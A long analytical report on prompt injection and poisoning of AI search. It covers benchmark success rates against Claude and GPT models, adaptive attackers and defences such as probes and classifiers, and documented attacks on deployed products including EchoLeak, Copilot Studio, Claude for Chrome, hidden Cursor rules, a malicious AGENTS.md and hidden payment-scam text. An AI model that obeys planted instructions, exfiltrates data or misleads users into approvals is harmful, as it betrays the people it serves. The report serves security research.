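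In early 2026 Germain, a BBC technology journalist, got a similar result with a single web page. *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* describes how he spent 20 minutes writing a post that declared him the best hot-dog eater among tech journalists. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that within a day Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not. Germain used his personal website, the kind of site where Liu and colleagues had no success. The difference may be that he was already a known journalist and that presumably few other pages covered the subject.

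Google then banned attempts to manipulate AI answers under its spam rules, as 24tv.ua's *AI-чатботи легко обманути* reports, but researchers got invented facts into answers even afterwards. Such tricks can also affect what people buy. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real ones.

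### Where legitimate influence ends

A model is usually right to follow a supplied document. In Wu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. If a share d of an application's documents is correct, a model that relies on them will be right about 0.94 × d of the time, which is better than ignoring them as long as more than half are correct. On questions about recent news, GPT-4o was right only 8.8% of the time without a document, so documents would help even if only a tenth were correct.

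An attacker exploits this reasonable habit by choosing the question. Almost every entry in a store can be accurate while all the passages retrieved for one question are false.

Whether a text's influence is legitimate depends on whether its claims are true, who made them and whether that person hid their interest in them. A restaurant's satisfied customer and its owner, posting under a false name, can write the same sentence. A job applicant's claim to speak fluent Spanish ought to affect a summary of their CV if it is true. A model can sometimes look these things up, but it cannot determine them from the wording alone. The line between legitimate and illegitimate influence is therefore less clear here than for injected commands, where an application can at least follow a rule that web pages have no authority to give commands.

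Luo and colleagues focus on what the user should be told rather than which source should win. They think a reply should make clear when the model's knowledge contradicts the document, which source each claim comes from, and how a reader could check the claims. A user could then overrule the model when the document is newer or has better information. This standard also applies to honest mistakes, since it doesn't depend on the writer's motive. It cannot help when the model knows nothing about the subject, as with an invented product, because there is no conflict to report.

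### Remedies and their measured effect

Researchers have tested several ways to make models less dependent on one false text.

| Remedy | Measured benefit | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that added medical text may be false (Zhou and colleagues) | Three models abandoned 10 to 14 percentage points fewer correct answers | Many losses remained |
| Put a true statement beside the false ones (Zhou and colleagues) | Abandoned answers fell from 51.5% to 18.7% | One model still abandoned 52.0% |
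| Let the model search the web and check sources (Zhou and colleagues) | On very hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's losses fell from 81.5% to 16.1% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% |
| Supply five documents instead of one (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o followed the false document 38% of the time, down from 58% | Claude Opus used correct documents less, 78% of the time instead of 90% |
| Compare the model's confidence with and without the document (Wu and colleagues) | GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4% | It wrongly kept its own answer more often, 8.5% instead of 2.1% |

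The confidence method generates one answer with the document and one without, and keeps the one whose tokens had the higher probability. Models almost always assign high probabilities when they have a document to copy from, so Wu and colleagues ranked each answer among others generated the same way and compared the ranks instead of the raw probabilities. The method works only if the model's provider reveals token probabilities.

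The large gains from true statements and web search depend on accurate text being available. In Zhou and colleagues' mixed test, each false sentence supported a different wrong answer, so the falsehoods contradicted one another. An attacker who planted several pages would make them agree. Web search helps with a medical question because reliable pages exist, but a search for the invented concept in Liu and colleagues' test would have found mainly the researchers' own articles.

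Agreement among several sources is also weaker evidence if they copy one another. Search Engine Journal's *The AI Slop Loop* reports that Perplexity described a September 2025 Google search update that never happened, citing the blogs of two marketing agencies. The article's writer suspects that automated sites copy such inventions from each other until an AI search service finds enough citations to treat them as fact. Counting the pages that repeat a claim would then make it look better supported than it is.

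Lynch and Harang recommended citations as a defense against misinformation. Citations let a reader see that a restaurant tip comes from one Reddit comment, but the comment may still be false. The cited sources may also not support the claim. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews had no support in the sources cited. Luo and colleagues found that when a document was more formal, replies distinguished its claims from the model's own less clearly. Formal writing also misled the medical models most.

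Vetting sources is the most direct remedy. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight sites with user-written content, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, which keeps out any text planted there. Co-STORM then used about 10 sources per question instead of 12.5, and the average quality score of its reports fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers still conclude that blocking makes the reports worse, arguing that their scores barely reflect the loss of the first-hand experience people look for on such sites. That is plausible, but they did not measure it. Blocking a fixed list of sites also doesn't keep out text planted elsewhere.

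Filters that look for suspicious writing did badly. They can catch the garbled strings used in some earlier attacks, because a small language model assigns those strings low probability. But the planted recommendations were more fluent than real Reddit comments, so such a filter would have removed the real comments first. Three versions of it reached AUROC values of only 0.62 to 0.68. Checking the finished reports did not help either, because a report with a planted recommendation differed less from its clean version than two clean reports on the same topic differed from each other. Liu and colleagues suggest looking for patterns across many posts, such as accounts that suddenly change subject or near-identical articles that appear on several sites at once, but they have not tested how well this works.

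## Attack tests on current models and their defences

Testers can score a planted command, such as one to forward a mailbox, by checking whether the agent carried it out. It can be harder to tell whether a planted restaurant tip has manipulated a model. Model makers and security companies publish success rates for planted commands, and newer models have generally resisted them better than older ones on the same test. Success rates against a single model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, still range from 0% to 91%, depending on the attacker, the setting and the safeguards.

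### How a test works

A tester starts with a set of scenarios, each containing a simulated workplace such as a mailbox or a code repository, an ordinary task from a user, a place where an outsider's text can appear, and a goal for the attacker, such as sending out private data. The agent comes across the planted text while working on the task. A checker then determines whether the attacker succeeded.

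Anthropic chooses the environments in its browser test so that the model always encounters the attack, so the result is the chance that an attack works once the agent has read it. A real attacker must first get the agent to visit the page containing the attack.

Suppose a test has S scenarios with n attempts at each, and let xᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j at scenario i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Testers commonly report two averages:

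attempt rate = (1 / Sn) × Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢⱼ

scenario rate = (1 / S) × Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢⱼ

The attempt rate is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the scenario rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. In the browser test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, 29 of 1,100 attempts succeeded, an attempt rate of 2.64%. Those successes fell in 10 of the 110 scenarios, a scenario rate of 9.1%. Some tests instead measure the chance of at least one success within k attempts, which is the scenario rate for an attacker who stops after k attempts.

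Testers may attack a model on its own or with the protections customers get, and Anthropic usually reports results for both. Anthropic's probes inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. Its "auto mode" adds a program that blocks tool calls it classifies as dangerous.

Test results also depend on whether the attacks are fixed or adaptive. In a fixed test, every model faces the same stored attacks. An adaptive attacker sees what the defence does and revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Most of the defences' designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the revised attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Anthropic cites the paper in its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 and warns that fixed sets of attacks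 can give a false sense of security.

### Results from November 2025 to September 2026

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | An earlier Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding | 0% | 0% in 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
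| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | Gray Swan's newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | The newer benchmark, enlarged | 0.1% | 0.7% within 10, 1.0% within 15 |

The company Gray Swan tests the security of AI models. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports rates as high as 92% for models such as Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1.

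Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting, according to results reported by VentureBeat. No attack worked in a constrained coding environment, but when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, the attacker usually succeeded eventually. With safeguards on, the success rate within 200 attempts was still 57.1%. The interface results without and with safeguards equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number in Anthropic's later computer-use tests, so they probably measure the share of a small set of scenarios in which an attack succeeded. Opus 4.6 also resisted every instruction planted in IH-Benchmark's tool results, but those attacks came from fixed templates.

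Anthropic stopped reporting the earlier benchmark because its models were close to a perfect score. Gray Swan built the newer one with model developers and two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its attacks come from public competitions in which participants write injections against leading models. Dziemian and colleagues describe one of these competitions in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026). The July 2026 version of the benchmark had 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, selected because they tended to work on more than one model. Each attack is designed to cause serious harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money.

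| Model, July 2026 | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models did best. They were at a disadvantage because they ran without extra safeguards, while the others ran as their makers offer them to the public, possibly with safeguards. The benchmark also favours models that the participants never attacked. Participants tailor their attacks to the models they are given, so those models do worse on the benchmark afterwards. For this reason Anthropic declined to compare Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the rest. Every newly released model has the same advantage, because the stored attacks predate it.

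Gray Swan itself ran the September round on the enlarged benchmark. The best model from another company was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others had rates between 24% and 53%.

### What repeated attempts add

With the formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the single-attempt rate predicts what persistence should achieve. The measured figures are lower.

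| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The gap arises because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. An attacker who has already broken an easy one gains nothing there from further success, and extra attempts at a hard one are mostly wasted. Suppose that a share s of the scenarios can be broken, with probability q on each attempt, and that the rest never give way. The chance of success within n attempts is then

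P(n) = s × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

If s is 63% and q is 7.5%, the formula gives 4.7% for one attempt, 34% for ten and 63% for 100, very close to the results for Opus 4.5. Because s and q could be chosen to fit the first and last figures, only the ten-attempt figure tests the formula. A formula in which scenarios range gradually from easy to hard would probably fit just as well.

Someone attacking one chosen system will almost certainly succeed within 100 attempts if it resembles one of the easy scenarios, but the same attacks may never work if it resembles a hard one. A persistent attacker could also look for a better attack, which can turn a hard scenario into an easy one.

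If an attacker instead sends the same email to many people, and each recipient's assistant reads it once, the expected number of successes is the number of recipients times the single-attempt success rate. At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.1%, a thousand emails would yield about 31 successes, and at Opus 5's 0.2%, about two. Uneven difficulty does not lower that expected number, but it makes the outcome less predictable. A thousand employees of one company may all use the same assistant with the same settings, so the attack could work on nearly all of them or on none.

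### One model, two sets of results

Opus 5 went through broadly the same tests in July and again in September, when Anthropic used it as a comparison for Fable 5.1.

| Test of Opus 5 with extended thinking | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | 2.0% | 4.8% |
| Coding, attempt rate | 0.56% | 2.68% |
| Coding, scenarios broken | 13 of 40 | 27 of 40 |
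| Computer use, attempt rate | 0.54% | 0.18% |

Between the July and September tests, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark. Anthropic also began requiring outside testers to leave on its misuse classifiers, which screen for requests about cyberattacks and dangerous biology. When a classifier flags a request, an older model answers instead of the new one. In the September coding test, Opus 4.8, which had done far worse than Opus 5 in July, answered 57% of the requests meant for Opus 5.

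The September results also corrected a labelling mistake. Gray Swan had marked some earlier runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking", but a default setting had changed and the models had reasoned before answering. The testers made the correction themselves, and a customer could not have found the mistake from the July tables alone.

### A stronger attacker

The coding figures come from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which combines search, reinforcement learning and ideas from human testers. Gray Swan trains Shade on the 40 test scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on the same scenarios against the newest models without adapting it to them, making 200 attempts per scenario.

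For September, Gray Swan built a version of Shade with longer training and more varied attacks.

| Model, with thinking | Attempt rate without probes | Scenarios broken | Attempt rate with probes | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
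| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

The improved attacker raised Opus 5's attempt rate from 2.68% to 90.9% on the same 40 scenarios, and it succeeded in all 13 scenarios where the older version had failed. The low rates on the earlier test were partly due to the weakness of the attacker.

The probes cut the share of attack attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but every scenario that could be broken without them could still be broken with them. When 18% of attempts succeed, an attacker needs about five or six tries on average. The probes are therefore a substantial defence against someone who can send only one email, but they only briefly delay someone who can keep trying unnoticed.

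Sonnet 5, a smaller and less capable model, was the hardest of the four to hijack without probes. More capable models are therefore not always safer, although Nvidia's red team found recent frontier models generally harder to manipulate.

All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through responses from its substitute, Opus 4.8. The cyber classifier sent about 64% of requests to Opus 4.8, which implies that Opus 4.8 was hijacked in roughly nine out of ten of the requests it received. No attack worked on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but the classifier had already removed whatever looked most like a cyberattack, so the planted text that reached Fable 5.1 may have been milder. The substitution exists to stop people misusing Fable's hacking skills, but in this test it sent the user's requests to a model that was easier for a stranger to control. Anthropic says it is working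 on how its classifiers interact.

Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive" and doesn't treat the rates as a forecast. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points are fair for a company's private agent but weaker for a coding tool that anyone can buy, because an attacker can practise on their own copy until an attack works and then use it on somebody else.

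### Zero successes in the browser

Anthropic's July browser test had 129 scenarios with attacks by professional testers, who got ten attempts at each.

| Model, with thinking | Attempt rate, bare model | Scenarios broken | Attempt rate, auto mode | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 0 of 129 |
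| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 1 of 129 |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* drew a hopeful conclusion from the zero result but noted that it holds only with auto mode on. Mythos 5 also reached zero, although attacks on the model alone succeeded in more than half the scenarios. These results are therefore mostly due to auto mode.

Finding no successful attacks in 129 scenarios also doesn't rule out failures. If an attacker could break a share p of scenarios, the chance of seeing no successes in 129 would be (1 − p)¹²⁹, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 2.3%. The result is therefore compatible with a system that an attacker could break in one situation out of fifty, even if real situations resembled the test exactly. In September one attack got past auto mode, after Fable 5 had handed over to Opus 4.8. Anthropic checked the successful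 attacks in that round by hand and rated the scenarios as low in severity.

The bound also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the test. The attacks in the September round were first developed against Opus 4.7, an older model. Attacks designed to defeat auto mode itself would be a harder test.

### Training models on attacks

A developer who finds attacks that work can retrain the model on them, a method called adversarial training. Automated tools can generate thousands of example attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology found that more examples do not necessarily give a better defence.

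Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. They then retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
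| Worst hijacking rate after retraining | 47.5% (19 of 40) | 27.5% (11 of 40) |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence. A difference of eight tasks out of 40 could be partly luck, but the researchers saw the same pattern in three of four setups. They picked the 40 tasks because simple attacks already worked on them, so the rates are for known weak spots.

The researchers' explanation is that an attack tool tends to reuse a trick once it finds one, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished. Both tools check for variety by comparing wording, so a tool can pass by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. The model then trains on thousands of versions of a few tricks. Edelman and colleagues saw something similar with role spoofing, where resistance to misleading content did little to protect against imitation formatting. The researchers do not claim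 that lack of variety is the only cause, and they have not checked their automatic measure of variety against human judgement.

The researchers' own system, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, stock attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded against up to 10% of the 40 weak spots. These attackers used a model with only 4 billion weights, and the researchers say attackers with a bigger budget might succeed more often.

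The rise from 0.5% to 10% again shows the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks, on a much smaller scale than in Nasr and colleagues' tests. PIPETTE's results come from four open models with 4 to 27 billion weights, so they don't show how well the same training would protect a frontier model. The lesson about counting attacks should still apply to models of any size, because an attack tool tends to repeat itself whichever model it targets.

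### Filters and the work left undone

A detection filter reads incoming text and removes whatever it classifies as an attack. It can score well on security and still make the agent useless, because the email that contains an injection may also contain the information the user needs.

The PIPETTE paper compared its training method with PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags. Under one attack on Qwen3-4B, PromptGuard blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE, but the agent using the filter finished the user's task only 16.19% of the time, compared with 58.10% for the agent trained with PIPETTE. With no attack, PIPETTE's agent finished 64.95% of tasks and the original model 61.86%, so the training did not reduce task completion.

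An attacker can exploit a filter like this deliberately. If the filter keeps flagged documents from reaching the accounts assistant, someone who wants a supplier to go unpaid could add a sentence to the invoice that sets off the filter, without having to take control of the assistant.

Success rates alone are therefore little help in judging whether a defence is worth having. The tables for Anthropic's coding tests give attack success rates per attempt and per scenario, with and without probes, but they don't show how often the agent finished the user's task or how often the probes blocked harmless text. The probes' benefit also varied widely between models. Against the stronger Shade, they cut the success rate per attempt by a factor of five for Opus 5 but by less than a fifth for Sonnet 5. In September's computer-use test they made no difference to Fable 5.1, which had failed only twice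 in 2,800 attempts without them.

### Different tests, different rankings

OpenAI tests its models with its own attacker, GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports the results from August 2026. Direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, placed in emails, web pages or tool results, succeeded far more often.

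| Model | GPT-Red, indirect attacks | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Sol ranks as the safest of the three on Gray Swan's benchmark but last on OpenAI's test. The figures are not comparable, because one column is an average over attempts and the other allows 15 tries. That difference in counting does not explain why the order reversed, though. Most likely, it reversed because the two tests contain different attacks and tasks. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in a deployed product.

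A low attack success rate can also result from the goal the attackers are given. Gray Swan's attackers try to cause irreversible harm, which a well-trained model may refuse to do no matter who asks. A single attack on Opus 5 worked 0.4% of the time in Gray Swan's September round, whereas ordinary requests that closely imitated a user's message nearly always succeeded against the same model in Edelman and colleagues' tests. The model may be protecting its user more by refusing dangerous actions than by recognising a stranger's text. If so, an injection that asks for something routine, such as adding a contact or accepting a meeting, would be much more likely to succeed.

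### The newest releases

Claude Opus 5.5 followed on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, it matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test reported. In separate tests it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison, so resistance to injected instructions and refusal of malicious requests do not always improve together.

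OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and six days later added a caution to the alignment section: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". This caution also applies to injection tests.

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Opus 4.8 still answers when the new model's cyber classifier blocks a request, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In early use, Anthropic recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks than with Fable 5.1, so Opus 4.8, the weaker model, should now answer less often. How much that helps depends on whether the remaining blocks fall on requests that an attacker has tampered with, as they mostly did in the coding tests.

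Fable 5.2 and its sibling Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. A model that takes a strange email to be part of a test may handle it more carefully than the same email in a customer's inbox, and the attack success rate measured in the test would then be lower than in real use.

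## Attacks and flaws found in deployed systems

Researchers have also successfully attacked products already in use. Since late 2025, security companies have found hostile text that fraudsters planted on live websites and, in one case, on a customer's computer. To judge a report of such an attack, it helps to know who could write into the context, what the model then did, and what acted on its output. When the attackers are criminals, it also matters whether anyone lost money or data.

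### Demonstrations by researchers

Researchers carried out the attacks in the table below as tests and named no victims. Lynch and Harang presented the payroll email that altered Copilot's answer and an attack on PandasAI, an open-source library that lets people ask plain-language questions about a table of data. Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity attacked a customer-service agent made with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without writing code. Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025. Manifold Security published its attack on Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, in July 2026.

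| Case | Who could write into the context | What the model did | What acted on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll email | Anyone who could email the employee | Asked for a password and put it in a link | The chat window, which made the link clickable |
| PandasAI (CVE-2024-12366) | Anyone who could type a question | Wrote hostile Python code | The host computer, which ran the code |
| Copilot Studio agent | Anyone who could email customer service | Revealed its tools and data sources, then fetched customer records | The agent's email tool, which sent the records out |
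| EchoLeak | Anyone who could email an employee | Put private data into the web address of an image | The chat page, which requested the image and so sent the data |
| Claude for Chrome | The maker of another extension in the same browser | Ran a built-in task that reads the user's mail, documents or calendar | The browser, already logged in to the user's accounts |

EchoLeak required less from its victim than the payroll email did, because the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question that made it retrieve the attacker's email.

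PandasAI is designed to answer questions by having a model write Python code and then running it. Someone who attacks a copy on their own laptop harms only themselves. The flaw is serious when a company runs the library on its server and lets other people ask the questions, because any of them can then run programs there. The CVE number was assigned to the library that ran the code, which is consistent with the Nvidia team's later argument that models should not receive CVE numbers.

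Sharbat attacked a copy of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey uses, not McKinsey's own system. The agent answered his emails with account records from its connected Salesforce database, and no employee had to read or approve anything. According to SC Media, Sharbat told the Black Hat audience that such agents often have filters on input and output but none between the model and its tools.

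Microsoft and Salesforce did more than Cursor's makers to address the flaws reported to them. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers and said it knew of no affected customers. It also blocked Sharbat's wording and paid a bounty. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that Salesforce confirmed it had closed, on 11 July 2025, a hole Zenity found in its product. Cursor's makers told Zenity that connections to outside tools were inherently risky and suggested changing the filter settings. After Lynch reported her findings, they added optional safeguards but did not fix the problems. The difference probably arises because Microsoft and Salesforce run these agents themselves and can change them for every customer at once, whereas Cursor runs on developers' computers under settings the developers choose.

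One of the problems in Cursor was in its rules file, a list of a project's coding conventions that the tool adds to the context. Lynch and Harang put instructions into such a file in characters that editors don't display, so a developer who opened it saw only a harmless sentence about secure code. Cursor normally asks before it runs a command, so one of the hidden instructions told the model to make up a reason for the developer to approve. Human approval is a weaker safeguard than it appears if the developer relies on an explanation shaped by the attacker's text.

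### Browser assistants in 2026

In *AI agent security*, Constantin (2026) counted four teams that published attacks on agents within about ten days in July 2026, including the hijacking of Claude for Chrome and the poisoning of an agent's memory. Constantin sees a common pattern in these attacks, in which a model's mistakes become exploitable once its owner gives it a mailbox, a calendar, a memory and the power to act.

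The Claude case fits that pattern only partly, because the mistake was in the ordinary software around the model. The extension has nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It never checked that the click came from a person, so another extension could forge one. The attacker only has to trigger one of the tasks Anthropic supplied, without writing a prompt. Training Claude to resist injected text would not help, because the instructions come from its own software.

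Manifold rated the flaw high severity, and critical for users who had let Claude act without asking, because the reading then happens silently. According to TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript*, Manifold had reported two flaws to Anthropic through its bounty programme, and the vulnerable code did not change in eight updates, up to the 7 July version. CyberScoop reported that LayerX, another browser security company, had earlier found a different bug in the extension that let any other extension, even one without special permissions, feed hidden instructions to Claude.

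Zenity attacked the same kind of product remotely, without the victim installing anything. Notebookcheck describes a demonstration in which a user asked Claude in Chrome to summarize an inbox containing an email the attacker had prepared. The assistant leaked the mailbox, shared the user's whole Google Drive with the attacker and gave up control of several accounts. The attack worked even in the mode where Claude asks before acting. Against Perplexity's Comet browser, Zenity used a calendar invitation that looked like a real meeting request. The assistant accessed files on the computer and misused a password manager that the user had left unlocked.

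In August 2025 a single researcher published a month of findings, which Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists. The affected products include ChatGPT, Cursor, Amp Code, Devin, OpenHands and Claude Code. These demonstrations come without success rates, but they show that the problem is not limited to one company. Some of the flaws were conventional, such as a file server from Anthropic that did not properly check which folders a request could reach.

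### Instructions planted by criminals

In October 2026, the company Forever Security reported a hostile AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. Coding agents treat AGENTS.md files as project instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes but contained instructions to install a malicious software package and send out login tokens. Nvidia's testers had used the same type of file against Codex in 2025. In their demonstration, a hostile library wrote the file only when it detected that Codex was running it, so a test without Codex would have missed the attack.

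Forever Security could not establish how the file reached the customer. It assumes the file came from a compromised website, because browsers can save some types of file without asking. If so, the operator of any site the customer visited could have put text into the agent's context. The company says it stopped the attack before meaningful damage. It later got both Codex and Claude Code to act on the file, so the attack did not depend on one vendor's product.

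Agents are meant to follow such files, so the researchers do not call this a bug and see nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch. They advise people not to start an agent in the Downloads folder. That is sensible, but users must still remember which folders a stranger can write to.

In July 2026 Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* described two sets of fraudulent websites. One posed as documentation for a Python library. Hidden text on the page said that fixing an error required a $3 developer licence, payable by card or in the cryptocurrency ether. The visible page offered human developers the same worthless licence. The operators filled the page with search terms so that an agent looking for help would find it.

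Zscaler built an agent with a browser and a payment tool and tested it on 26 models, with no spending limit and no real money at stake. Four made the payment: two of Meta's Llama models, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. An agent that can pay without limits or approval is an especially easy target, so the test shows how far the attack could go rather than how often it works.

The second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and its hidden text claimed to be the authoritative source. Here the result depended on what else the agent had read.

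| What the agent had read | Models that accepted the fake site |
|---|---|
| The fake site and the official one | 0 of 26 |
| The fake site and other pages, but not the official one | 1 (GPT-5.4) |
| The fake site alone | 1 (Claude Sonnet 4.5) |

All of Zscaler's results came from its own sandbox, although it calls them "measurable real-world impact". The criminals' ether wallet had received payments, but all of them were larger than the fee on the page, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier scams. It did not identify any agent that had paid.

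Others have since overstated the harm. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (OECD, 2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, says that the campaigns resulted in financial losses. The entry labels its summary as AI-generated and warns that it does not represent the organisation's official views. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) states that the results came from Zscaler's own tests. Anyone who counts incidents from the database without opening the original report would therefore record financial losses that have not been shown to have occurred.

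One of the sites that Zscaler linked to the payment scam was already on a list in *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Adding up the campaigns in the companies' reports would therefore count some of them twice.

Unit 42 also found an advertisement for supposedly military sunglasses, with a fake discount and fake customer comments. Its operators had added hidden text to convince AI ad checkers that a compliance team had already approved the content. Unit 42 describes this as the first known attempt of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack fooled an ad checker in real use.

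Criminals who can alter a developer's files can add a command to an AI assistant's settings, which is more dependable than persuading the model. Tenable analysed Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public software registries and steals credentials. It searches a developer's computer for the settings of Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Codex and other assistants, and adds a command that runs the malware whenever the developer starts a session. Google Cloud described a similar trick in a "coding challenge", whose configuration file led to hostile code running when a developer opened the folder. Security programs missed the file for several days, and Google linked it to a threat actor that it tracks.

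In both cases ordinary software runs the command, and the model cannot refuse it. These attacks are not prompt injection, although they affect the same coding tools. Interest in prompt injection is also growing. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for it.

### How much planted text is on the web

The most detailed count of prompt injections on the web comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari et al., 2026). Khodayari et al. searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They reviewed the 27,860 matches and found that 12,075 were real instructions to AI systems. The rest were mostly things like tutorials and articles about prompt injection. The real instructions appeared on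 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million, and on 285 of 24.8 million hosts.

Two search engines for internet-connected servers, Censys and Shodan, supplied another 3,312 cases. The researchers then sorted all 15,387 cases by purpose, and some had more than one.

| Apparent purpose | Planted instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce garbage | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
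| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
| Override the task, purpose unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

Most of these instructions are acts of protest or self-defence by people who don't want machines collecting their pages. In Common Crawl, site operators had written 81% of them, and visitors' comments accounted for only 1.8%. Human readers could not see 87% of the instructions.

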